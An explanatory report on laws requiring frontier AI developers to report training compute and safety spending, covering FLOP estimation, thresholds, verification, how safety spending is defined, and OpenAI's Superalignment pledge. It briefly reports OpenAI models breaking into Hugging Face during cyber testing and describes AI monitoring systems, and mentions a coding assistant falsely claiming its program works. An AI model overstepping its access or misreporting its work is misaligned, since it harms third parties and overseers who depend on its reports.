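# Mandatory reporting of compute and safety spending by AI developers, and how such duties are enforced

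## What a reporting duty consists of

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to a specified recipient by a specified date. For example, companies that sell shares to the public must file their accounts with a securities regulator, and government agencies must submit spending plans to the legislatures that fund them. Such duties are only a few years old for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A legislator drafting one will eventually consider asking how much computing power a company uses, and how much money and computing power it devotes to keeping its systems from causing harm.

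Compute and safety spending both depend on how a handful of companies privately divide their computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes three uses for that power at a leading AI company: serving customers, building stronger models, and making models less likely to do harm. All three run on the same chips, so capacity used for one is unavailable for the others.

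Outsiders see little of how the companies choose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual grading of how much AI developers disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and newly graded companies may explain some of the fall, but the paper treats it as a real deterioration. It lists training compute among the subjects companies disclose least about.

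The best public figures come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In October 2026 it published a prospectus, which companies must do before selling shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of that, though Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. Much less is public about safety spending, and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* noted that an earlier draft of the prospectus gave no amount for safety research. Anthropic published two figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a voluntary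 post of September 2026. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power used for AI research in one sample week in July, and about 12 percent of the part used for research that AI itself carried out. The public figures therefore cover at least a year and a half of Anthropic's total spending on computing power, but only one week of the safety share.

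### The terms

Compute is the computing power a company uses to train, test or run AI models. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2 (2019). One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 630 years for that many, so developers run many thousands of chips at once.

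A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Belfield describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard. According to a guide by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, the safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act normally apply at 10^25 FLOP. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's threshold.

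Safety spending is the money, staff time and compute that a developer uses to find, prevent or contain harm from its models. People disagree about what counts. A safety share is safety spending divided by a stated total, so it depends heavily on which total is used. A company that buys $10 billion of compute, uses $6 billion of it for research and spends $300 million on safety can truthfully report a safety share of 5 percent of research compute or 3 percent of all compute.

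### One report, followed through seven links

A reporting duty has seven parts: who must report, what they must report, by when, to whom, how someone checks it, what happens if they don't comply, and who uses the result. If any part fails, the law remains in force but the legislator learns little or nothing.

Larkfield is an invented company covered by an invented statute. The statute requires every frontier developer to tell a state technology office, by 1 March each year, how much compute it used in the previous year and what share of its research compute went to safety.

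Larkfield's lawyers begin by asking whether the company has to report at all. It trained its main model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then used another 2 × 10^25 on post-training, the further training that refines a model after the initial run. If the statute counts both, Larkfield is over the 10^26 threshold. If it counts only the initial run, or doesn't specify, Larkfield can avoid reporting, and the office has no grounds to ask it anything. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns of this kind of loophole. Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that training methods differ in how much capability they yield for a given amount of compute, so the uncounted part may be significant. Narrow coverage does have an advantage, though. Belfield expects frontier rules to reach only five to ten very large companies, for which compliance would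 cost little compared with development.

If Larkfield concedes that it falls under the statute, what it must report depends on the wording. If the drafters had asked for "a description of investment in safety", a paragraph about significant and growing resources would be enough. California's legislature recognized this problem when it passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI. In a finding reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of legal rules and example cases, it called for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective". Standardization is the hardest of these to achieve because companies can classify the same work differently. Soni reports that when compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. Another company could count the same work as safety and report a larger safety share without doing anything differently. The drafters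 could also ask for a forward plan, which sets out intended spending over the next several years, and a variance report, which compares the plan with what the company did and explains the difference.

A reporting duty also needs a deadline, because compute budgets grow so fast that old figures are nearly useless. According to figures Gan takes from Anthropic's prospectus, the company's quarterly compute bill rose from $1.39 billion in the spring of 2025 to $5.56 billion a year later. A report that arrived a year late would therefore show only a quarter of the company's current compute spending. Gan cautions that Anthropic was among the fastest growers, so delays would usually do less damage than this. A statute that requires a report "annually" without naming a date is even worse, because a developer can always say that the report is in preparation.

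The choice of recipient matters because a regulator can receive trade secrets in confidence and so can ask for more, while publication reaches readers the regulator would never have thought of. Anthropic argues for giving such measurements to the public as well as to governments and outside evaluators. In Larkfield's case the report goes to the technology office, where it will go unused if nobody can interpret a figure in FLOP.

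Larkfield reports that 9 percent of its research compute went to safety, a figure that would be hard to check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used some 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An estimate that loose could expose a wildly false total, but it can't show how a company divides that total. The company's own records may not help much either. Anthropic's prospectus, as Gan quotes it, describes planning compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and the 6 percent figure rests on best-effort labels for a single week. An auditor would have no ledger of compute by purpose to check. The statute could at least require an attestation, in which a named officer signs that the figures are accurate and is liable if they are not. That would give someone inside Larkfield a reason to start keeping a ledger.

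Outside reviewers can find problems that a count of filings would miss. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, the automation of AI research. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and they objected to the sample size and framing of a survey it relied on.

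If Larkfield files nothing, it has to face a penalty. Suppose the penalty is a $1 million fine. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and a company earning at that rate takes in $1 million about every sixteen minutes. A rational finance director at such a company might well choose to pay the fine rather than build the ledger. Belfield suggests a stronger penalty, which is to let companies accumulate advanced chips only if they comply. Any penalty also needs an official with the authority and willingness to impose it.

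Finally, someone has to use the figures. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describe one possible use in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They suggest that if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, companies should get incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into work that makes further automation safer. A government could hardly tell whether Larkfield had moved anything without figures from before and after. Without a use like this, even an accurate report just goes into an archive, and Larkfield will notice that nobody asked about it. Anthropic, which supported several state transparency laws, concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient".

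### Four kinds of failure

For the legislature, each of these failures has one of four results: no report, a late report, an empty report, or a report that nobody reads. Distinguishing them matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

A missing report is the easiest failure to detect, provided that somebody keeps a list of who owes one. Where no duty exists, a company can withhold what it knows indefinitely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes how ExxonMobil researchers modelled global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. A late report is also easy to detect, but it is easy to excuse, and a regulator who tolerates one missed deadline will find the next one harder to enforce.

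A report can arrive on time and meet the letter of the law yet disclose almost nothing. Tobacco regulation, whose history Bommasani and colleagues also recount, provides an example. From 1966, American cigarette packs had to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this single line in place of something stronger, and they held far more evidence about the danger than it conveyed. Counting compliant packs would not have revealed that gap. Fines for missing reports do not prevent empty ones and may encourage them, since a company can avoid the fine by filing something thin. It helps to have a precise specification of what to report and a reader who can tell when a figure is missing.

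The hardest failure to spot is when the recipient doesn't read the report, because the company has done everything required of it. Penalizing the company won't fix this.

### Why ask for inputs

Legislators care about whether AI systems cause harm, but they ask developers to report inputs such as money and compute, partly because information about results comes late. Developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training it, as Belfield notes, or even after releasing it, whereas a company knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before the run begins. Information about results is also incomplete, and Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that tracks what developers disclose, finds that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown. Companies also make promises in terms of inputs. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it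 had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI, over four years. Outsiders can't hold a company to such a pledge without seeing both the safety compute and the total.

The main doubt is whether inputs say much about safety. Hooker (2024) asked early on whether passing some level of compute changes a model's risk at all. On the safety side the link is weaker, if anything. Anthropic itself cautions, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some of the research relies more on people than on chips. Its draft prospectus also called the returns on its safety investments unclear, as The Indian Express reported. Gan's model gives a sense of how loose the connection could be. It assumes that half of what a company learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, and that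 the other half grows with the square root of the compute put in. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent then speeds up learning by only about a fifth:

½ × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.21

Those are assumptions chosen to make the model run. Gan lists the rate at which safety work reduces danger among the quantities still to be measured.

This doubt seems strong enough to rule out treating a high safety share as proof that a company is safe, but it is a weaker objection to using the figures to notice neglect. Suppose Larkfield's safety share drops from 9 percent to 2 percent while its research compute quadruples. Safety work then gets 8 units of compute for every 9 it got before, so the safety team could truthfully deny any serious cut. A legislator who saw only the share might think safety work had collapsed, and one who saw only the absolute amount might think little had changed. A legislator with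 both figures can see that research compute grew fourfold while safety compute fell slightly, and can ask the company why.

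## How a developer's compute is measured and checked

A data centre has no meter for FLOP, so a developer has to estimate its training compute from other records. It can base the estimate on the model's design or on chip usage, and the choice affects what the figure includes and who can check it.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

The first method needs the number of parameters, which are the values inside a model that training adjusts, and the number of tokens, the word fragments the model trains on. For each token the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly:

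6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Many models now use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those active parameters count in this calculation. A model with 2 × 10^12 parameters that uses a fifth of them on each token would therefore take the same compute to train on the same number of tokens.

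The formula leaves out some computation, mainly that used to relate tokens to one another across long texts, but this rarely changes the total much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the formula with a fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the fuller calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

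The second method starts from the hardware:

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that training achieves. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation.

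An outsider usually has to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 percent, which would put the same run between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26. Peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so assuming the wrong format makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about two.

The hardware method covers any kind of training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task and is then trained to favour whatever worked. A formula based on one prediction and one correction per token can miss much of the compute those attempts use. However, a log of chip use shows only that a chip was busy, not what it was doing. The parameter method can assign every operation to a stage of training, but the developer must reveal the model's size and the amount of training data, which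 most companies guard closely. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, but would have developers report both so that a regulator can compare them.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, reported both figures above for a single model. The hardware figure is more than four times the other and is the only one above 10^26. At 40 percent utilisation, the cluster could have finished a run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP in about 21 days, so the regulator would want to know what the cluster did for the other 69 days. Larkfield might have an innocent explanation, such as a long stretch of reinforcement learning or customers using the same chips.

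According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods normally agree to within a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses. They suggest that a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of non-compliance. That seems too lenient for a duty that depends on a threshold, because a company could report a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP as 6 × 10^25 and escape the duty while staying within a factor of ten.

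### Which operations count

Even a developer with perfect logs needs a rule for which work counts toward a model's training compute. The rule mattered less when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pre-training, the long initial run, then made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Later stages have since grown. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

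Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities when deciding whether the model crosses the threshold for the AI Act's strictest duties. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model produces). If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100.

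The European Commission lets developers leave out compute used for safety testing, for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, and for research that informed staff but did not contribute directly to the model. They can also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. A company could therefore use 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a parent, distil it into a smaller model with another 2 × 10^25, and count only the second figure for the model it sells. Whether it must report the parent depends on whether the law covers models that a company trains but never releases.

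These rules can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose Larkfield used the 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP calculated above to pre-train its next model. Suppose it also had a model of the same size write 2 × 10^13 tokens of private synthetic data, and kept a tenth of them. Writing a token requires only the prediction step, so this took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The table applies the Commission's rules to the whole project.

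| Work on Larkfield's model | FLOP | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Synthetic data that Larkfield kept | 0.16 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Synthetic data that Larkfield discarded | 1.44 × 10^25 | Yes |
| An earlier run that Larkfield abandoned | 4 × 10^25 | No |

The total is 1.03 × 10^26, just above a threshold of 10^26. Larkfield would fall below the threshold if only pre-training counted, or if the rule ignored the discarded data. The abandoned run would raise the total to 1.43 × 10^26, but it doesn't count because Larkfield learned from it without using any of it in the final model. If the engineers had restarted from a saved copy of that run, the compute used to produce the copy would seem to count, since the guidelines include the training behind any existing parameters that a developer builds into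 a new model.

The Commission allows an error of 30 percent of the reported estimate in either direction. The true figure behind Larkfield's 1.03 × 10^26 could therefore be anywhere from 7.2 × 10^25 to 1.34 × 10^26, and a developer that honestly estimated 8 × 10^25 might actually be above the threshold. The margin makes little difference to a company far above the threshold. Developers must also record their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which a regulator can question when a figure falls just short.

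The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, makes its own proposals in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. It agrees with the Commission that every operation counts equally, whatever the number format, and that developers leave out discarded versions of a model and calculations they repeat only to save memory. The Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. This allowance is narrower than the Commission's 30 percent because it covers shortcuts in the arithmetic, while the Commission's covers error from every source. The brief has no rule for synthetic data. The Forum also proposes that when several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one in each six-month period, and the developer may use its own evaluation to decide which is best.

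Outside experts disagree with the Commission too. Erben and colleagues would generally leave synthetic data out of the count, partly because it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains any or which model wrote it, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists it. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's wording appears to require adding all ten, giving 10^26. Unless the law specifies which method to use, two honest companies could report figures that differ tenfold for identical work.

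### Does a single run track capability?

Legislators use a threshold on training compute because they expect models trained with more compute to be more capable. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, may be an exception. It outperformed its predecessor GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably took less compute to train.

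Epoch AI attributes this to new methods of post-training for models that reason through a problem before answering. By its rough estimate, these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training. Epoch AI cautions that the estimate comes from limited data and varies by benchmark. OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model, so the comparison is an inference, though Epoch AI considers it very likely to be correct.

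A threshold set between the two models would have covered only the weaker one. GPT-5 was not the only leading model with relatively low training compute. Epoch AI finds that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so these models used less than 6 × 10^25. If these estimates are right, a threshold of 10^26 on the final run would have missed most of the best models of that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform the leading models from rival companies.

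Epoch AI expected the departure from the trend to be temporary. Post-training could grow quickly because it started as a small share of total training compute, but once that share was no longer small, developers would need more compute overall. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Lowering the threshold would cover more of the capable models, but also many others. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 so that regulators can focus on the ten to twenty most advanced models. They assume that these are also the models with the most compute, but GPT-5 is a reason to doubt this.

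Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, proposes using compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would be examined more closely, and the results would determine which safety measures it needs. This works well for models that use a lot of compute but turn out to be harmless. It works less well for a model like GPT-5, which would not be examined if the threshold were too high. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting its AI Office classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

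### Four quantities a law could ask for

OpenAI's total research effort almost certainly grew while its final training run shrank. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A legislator who asked only about the final run would have seen a decline. A reporting duty therefore needs to specify whether it covers the compute for one training run, a year's research compute, the compute for serving users, or the number of chips the company owns or rents.

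The compute for a single training run relates to one model, so it suits a law that attaches duties to models. A year's research compute also includes experiments, failed runs and models that the company never releases, which can make up most of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving users. Research compute is the more useful total for a legislator who wants a share of compute to go to safety.

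Compute for serving users mostly reflects demand. It also affects capability somewhat, because newer models can give better answers by using more compute on each question, and measures of training compute don't include this. The number of chips is the easiest quantity to verify, but it measures only a company's capacity, not how the company uses it.

If Larkfield controls 300,000 of the chips described earlier and runs them all year at 40 percent utilisation, they perform about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The 90-day run used 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 8 percent of that total. A law that required Larkfield to report only the run would leave the other 92 percent unaccounted for.

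A law could require developers to report spending instead of FLOP, but the figures would then depend on accounting choices. Epoch AI's $5 billion estimate for 2024 is based on press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", which is one year's share of the cost of equipment that lasts several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year life, so it doubled the $1 billion to recover the full price. A four-year life would have made the total $7 billion. A company reporting to a government could likewise choose whichever equipment life produced the figure it preferred.

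### What developers disclose now

Very little information about developers' compute is public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, graded 13 companies on nine questions about compute, covering topics such as the final training run, total compute including research, hardware, energy use and how a company divides compute among its teams. Announcing the results, Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 report so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about it.

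Companies have also stopped disclosing information they once gave. In 2024 several told the index for the first time how many FLOP and what hardware they had used. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP, along with its energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, although it scored 66 out of 100 and finished among the top three companies. So a company can be comparatively open overall and still withhold its compute. The index's new questions can't explain AI21's change, because the company stopped giving figures it had already published.

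Outsiders can rarely use the parameter formula to fill the gap. The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI, that scored zero on basic information about their models, a category that includes model size. Outside estimates for these companies have to rely on hardware, press reports of spending, or comparison with similar models, so they have larger errors.

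### Checking a figure from outside

A regulator with legal powers can get better evidence than this. The main danger is under-reporting, since a developer can avoid the duty by appearing to fall below the threshold. A check is therefore useful if it can show that a developer used more compute than it reported.

Cloud bills are a promising way to check reported compute, because many developers rent chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which record usage in order to charge for it. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP on the chips described earlier takes about 50 million chip-hours, whereas running 100,000 chips for 90 days takes 216 million. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the bills would be $125 million and $540 million. If Larkfield reported the smaller run but had paid the larger bill, it would need to explain the $415 million difference.

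The bill gives only an upper limit on the training run, because Larkfield may have used some of those hours for other work. Cloud providers' technical records can narrow this down. Erben and colleagues point out that using tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for long enough would be evidence of a large training run. But a developer could divide its work among several providers to hide the total. The check is also weaker when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, as at Google. Jurisdiction is also an obstacle for the EU, since about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider to confirm the reported figure.

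Records of chip purchases are more useful for finding companies that should have reported than for checking reports. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40 percent utilisation, these could perform about 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for 44 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who knew this could reasonably question such a company if it had filed nothing, but couldn't tell whether a run had used 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Purchase records also miss rented chips. To track chips after their sale, Belfield proposes a registry with a unique identifier for each advanced chip, backed by random audits.

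Electricity use provides a check on compute regardless of who owns the chips. AI21's 2024 disclosure gives a rough conversion rate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP per 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, a run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP would need 68 to 91 gigawatt-hours, and one of 3.1 × 10^26 would need 295 to 394, so even an imprecise rate is enough to distinguish the two. The rate would need regular updating because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, and an old rate would underestimate an honest company's compute.

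A single meter may also cover training, customer traffic and other tenants, and a large run may use several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster because no single cluster had enough compute, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT-4.5*. A regulator who examined each site separately could see only moderate loads and miss the large run.

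Erben and colleagues also propose checking reported compute against benchmark results. More compute usually produces better results, so a model that does unusually well for its reported compute would prompt an investigation. GPT-5 illustrates the weakness of this check, which is that a developer that had found a more efficient method would look the same as one that had under-reported. Investigators would need the developer's internal records to tell the difference.

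Those records are hard to use in raw form. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues would let developers submit averages instead of a log for every chip. Averages are easier to read but also easier to falsify. Belfield describes a more direct approach, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. This protects trade secrets, but it also means the auditor can't tell whether a chip is training a stronger model or running a safety experiment.

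## What counts as safety spending

Even an auditor who could see what every chip in a data centre was doing would need a rule for which work counts as safety. Business Today reports that Anthropic has acknowledged the industry has no standard rule. One test is whether a developer would pay for the same work if its models were harmless. Applying the test often takes judgement, but it helps to separate work done because of danger from work a company would do anyway to sell a good product.

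Suppose Larkfield spends $25 billion a year, $10 billion of it on research. Five items in its budget could arguably count as safety spending.

### Five candidates

Larkfield spends $0.3 billion on alignment and interpretability research, which has the best claim to count as safety spending because much of it concerns future models and few customers would pay for it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines alignment as the work of making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The boundary between alignment and capabilities work is sometimes unclear. OpenAI now applies its alignment techniques during the ordinary reinforcement learning of its most capable models, so a single run may teach a model both to solve harder problems and to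 be honest about how it solved them. If such a run costs $200 million, including $10 million for the honesty training, a developer could defend either figure as alignment spending.

Tests for dangerous capabilities cost Larkfield $0.15 billion. They check whether a model could, for example, break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon. A company with harmless models would have little reason to run them, so they are fairly clearly safety work. But a developer that sells cybersecurity tools also learns how good its product is from these tests. A badly run test can also cause harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, while they were being tested for offensive cyber skills.

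Developers may have a second reason to label work as safety testing. The European Commission lets them exclude such testing from a model's training compute, so the label could help keep the model below the legal threshold as well as raise the company's safety share.

Monitoring running models costs $0.6 billion. In OpenAI's system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

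Monitoring prevents harm, but its cost depends on how much the models are doing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that a monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. If that number doubled, Anthropic would need roughly twice as much monitoring to stay as safe as it was, and its monitoring bill would probably rise sharply. Some monitoring of customers also has an ordinary business purpose, such as catching fraud.

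Larkfield spends $0.45 billion on protecting its model weights, the parameters of a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI included stronger weight protection and encryption among the steps it took in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk. But weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and it would guard them even if the model were harmless. A fair rule might count only the spending beyond what an equally valuable trade secret would need, though a company would struggle to work out that amount. Isolating a model so that it can't reach the internet during tests is easier to classify, because the purpose is to contain the model itself.

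The largest item, at $1 billion, has the weakest claim of the five to count as safety spending. It is training that teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and admit what it doesn't know. Customers want most of this anyway. A coding assistant that falsely claims its program works is a bad product, and Larkfield would pay to fix it even if nobody worried about danger. There is still a case for counting training for honesty, which OpenAI treats as alignment work, because people can't safely oversee a model that misreports what it did.

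Some safety measures involve little or no spending. In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It says meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Holding back a dangerous run might protect people more than any of Larkfield's five items, but the company mainly loses time. To include that loss in a safety budget, it would have to guess how much it would have earned by going ahead.

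### How the definition changes the share

The table adds Larkfield's items one at a time, starting with the strongest claim.

| What Larkfield counts | Safety spending | Share of research spending ($10bn) | Share of all spending ($25bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | $0.3bn | 3% | 1.2% |
| The above plus dangerous-capability tests | $0.45bn | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| The above plus monitoring | $1.05bn | 10.5% | 4.2% |
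| The above plus security of model weights | $1.5bn | 15% | 6% |
| The above plus behaviour training | $2.5bn | 25% | 10% |

Larkfield could publish any of these figures without misstating a single dollar. The largest is about twenty times the smallest.

The 25 percent figure may also be wrong. Developers normally pay for monitoring customers' use out of the budget for serving customers. If Larkfield paid for $0.4 billion of its monitoring this way, only $2.1 billion of the $2.5 billion is research money, and the correct share of research spending is 21 percent. A rule for a safety share therefore has to ensure that all spending in the numerator is also in the denominator.

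The result also depends on whether the company counts money, compute or people. Suppose Larkfield spends $0.2 billion of the $0.3 billion for alignment and interpretability on salaries and the other $0.1 billion on compute. If $7 billion of its research budget goes to compute, alignment and interpretability take 3 percent of the research budget but only 1.4 percent of the compute.

Counting staff would capture safety work that compute figures miss, but little staffing data is public. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of highly capable future AI had fallen that year from about 30 to about 16. Anthropic says that "hundreds of people" there work on safeguards, but doesn't define who belongs in the group. The two figures clearly refer to different kinds of work.

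The balance between people and compute is also changing as AI does more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of AI research spending, roughly the part that pays for equipment and computing instead of staff. If Larkfield's AI agents took over a safety study that people used to do, the cost would move from salaries to compute. The share of its compute that goes to safety could then rise even though Larkfield did no more safety research than before.

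### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to research how to control superhuman AI. The company promised this research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The pledge covered 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so any later growth in the company's compute would make the promised amount a smaller share of the total. The pledge also left the timetable open. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of the compute in the final year.

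These readings can produce very different results. If a developer had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total doubled every year, it could give the team either 20 units or 5 units annually and keep its promise on at least one reading. At 20 units, the team's share of all compute would fall from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth. At 5 units, it would fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

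OpenAI seems to have fallen short of even the less generous reading. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

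Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted as a board member to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Jan Leike, the other co-leader, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The evidence that the team lacked compute is therefore good, though nobody has published how much it received.

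Proving that OpenAI broke the pledge is harder. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI could claim that it always meant to provide most of the compute at the end. Disbanding the team makes that hard to believe, unless OpenAI counted other teams' work toward the pledge. It had some basis for doing so. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that, in Kahn's account, emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work about future ones. Compute for such tests would be safety spending under most definitions, but it would not obviously be what OpenAI promised in 2023.

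Later accounts haven't settled the matter, although US senators asked OpenAI about the pledge. In a 2026 New Yorker profile based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, Altman said that his "vibes" did not fit with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI had disbanded safety-focused teams and allegedly scaled back safety measures. This supports the view that the company's priorities had changed, but it doesn't show how much compute went to safety work.

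### The figures from 2026

Developers have since published more figures, all voluntarily. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Public information about safety spending is just as dependent on such releases.

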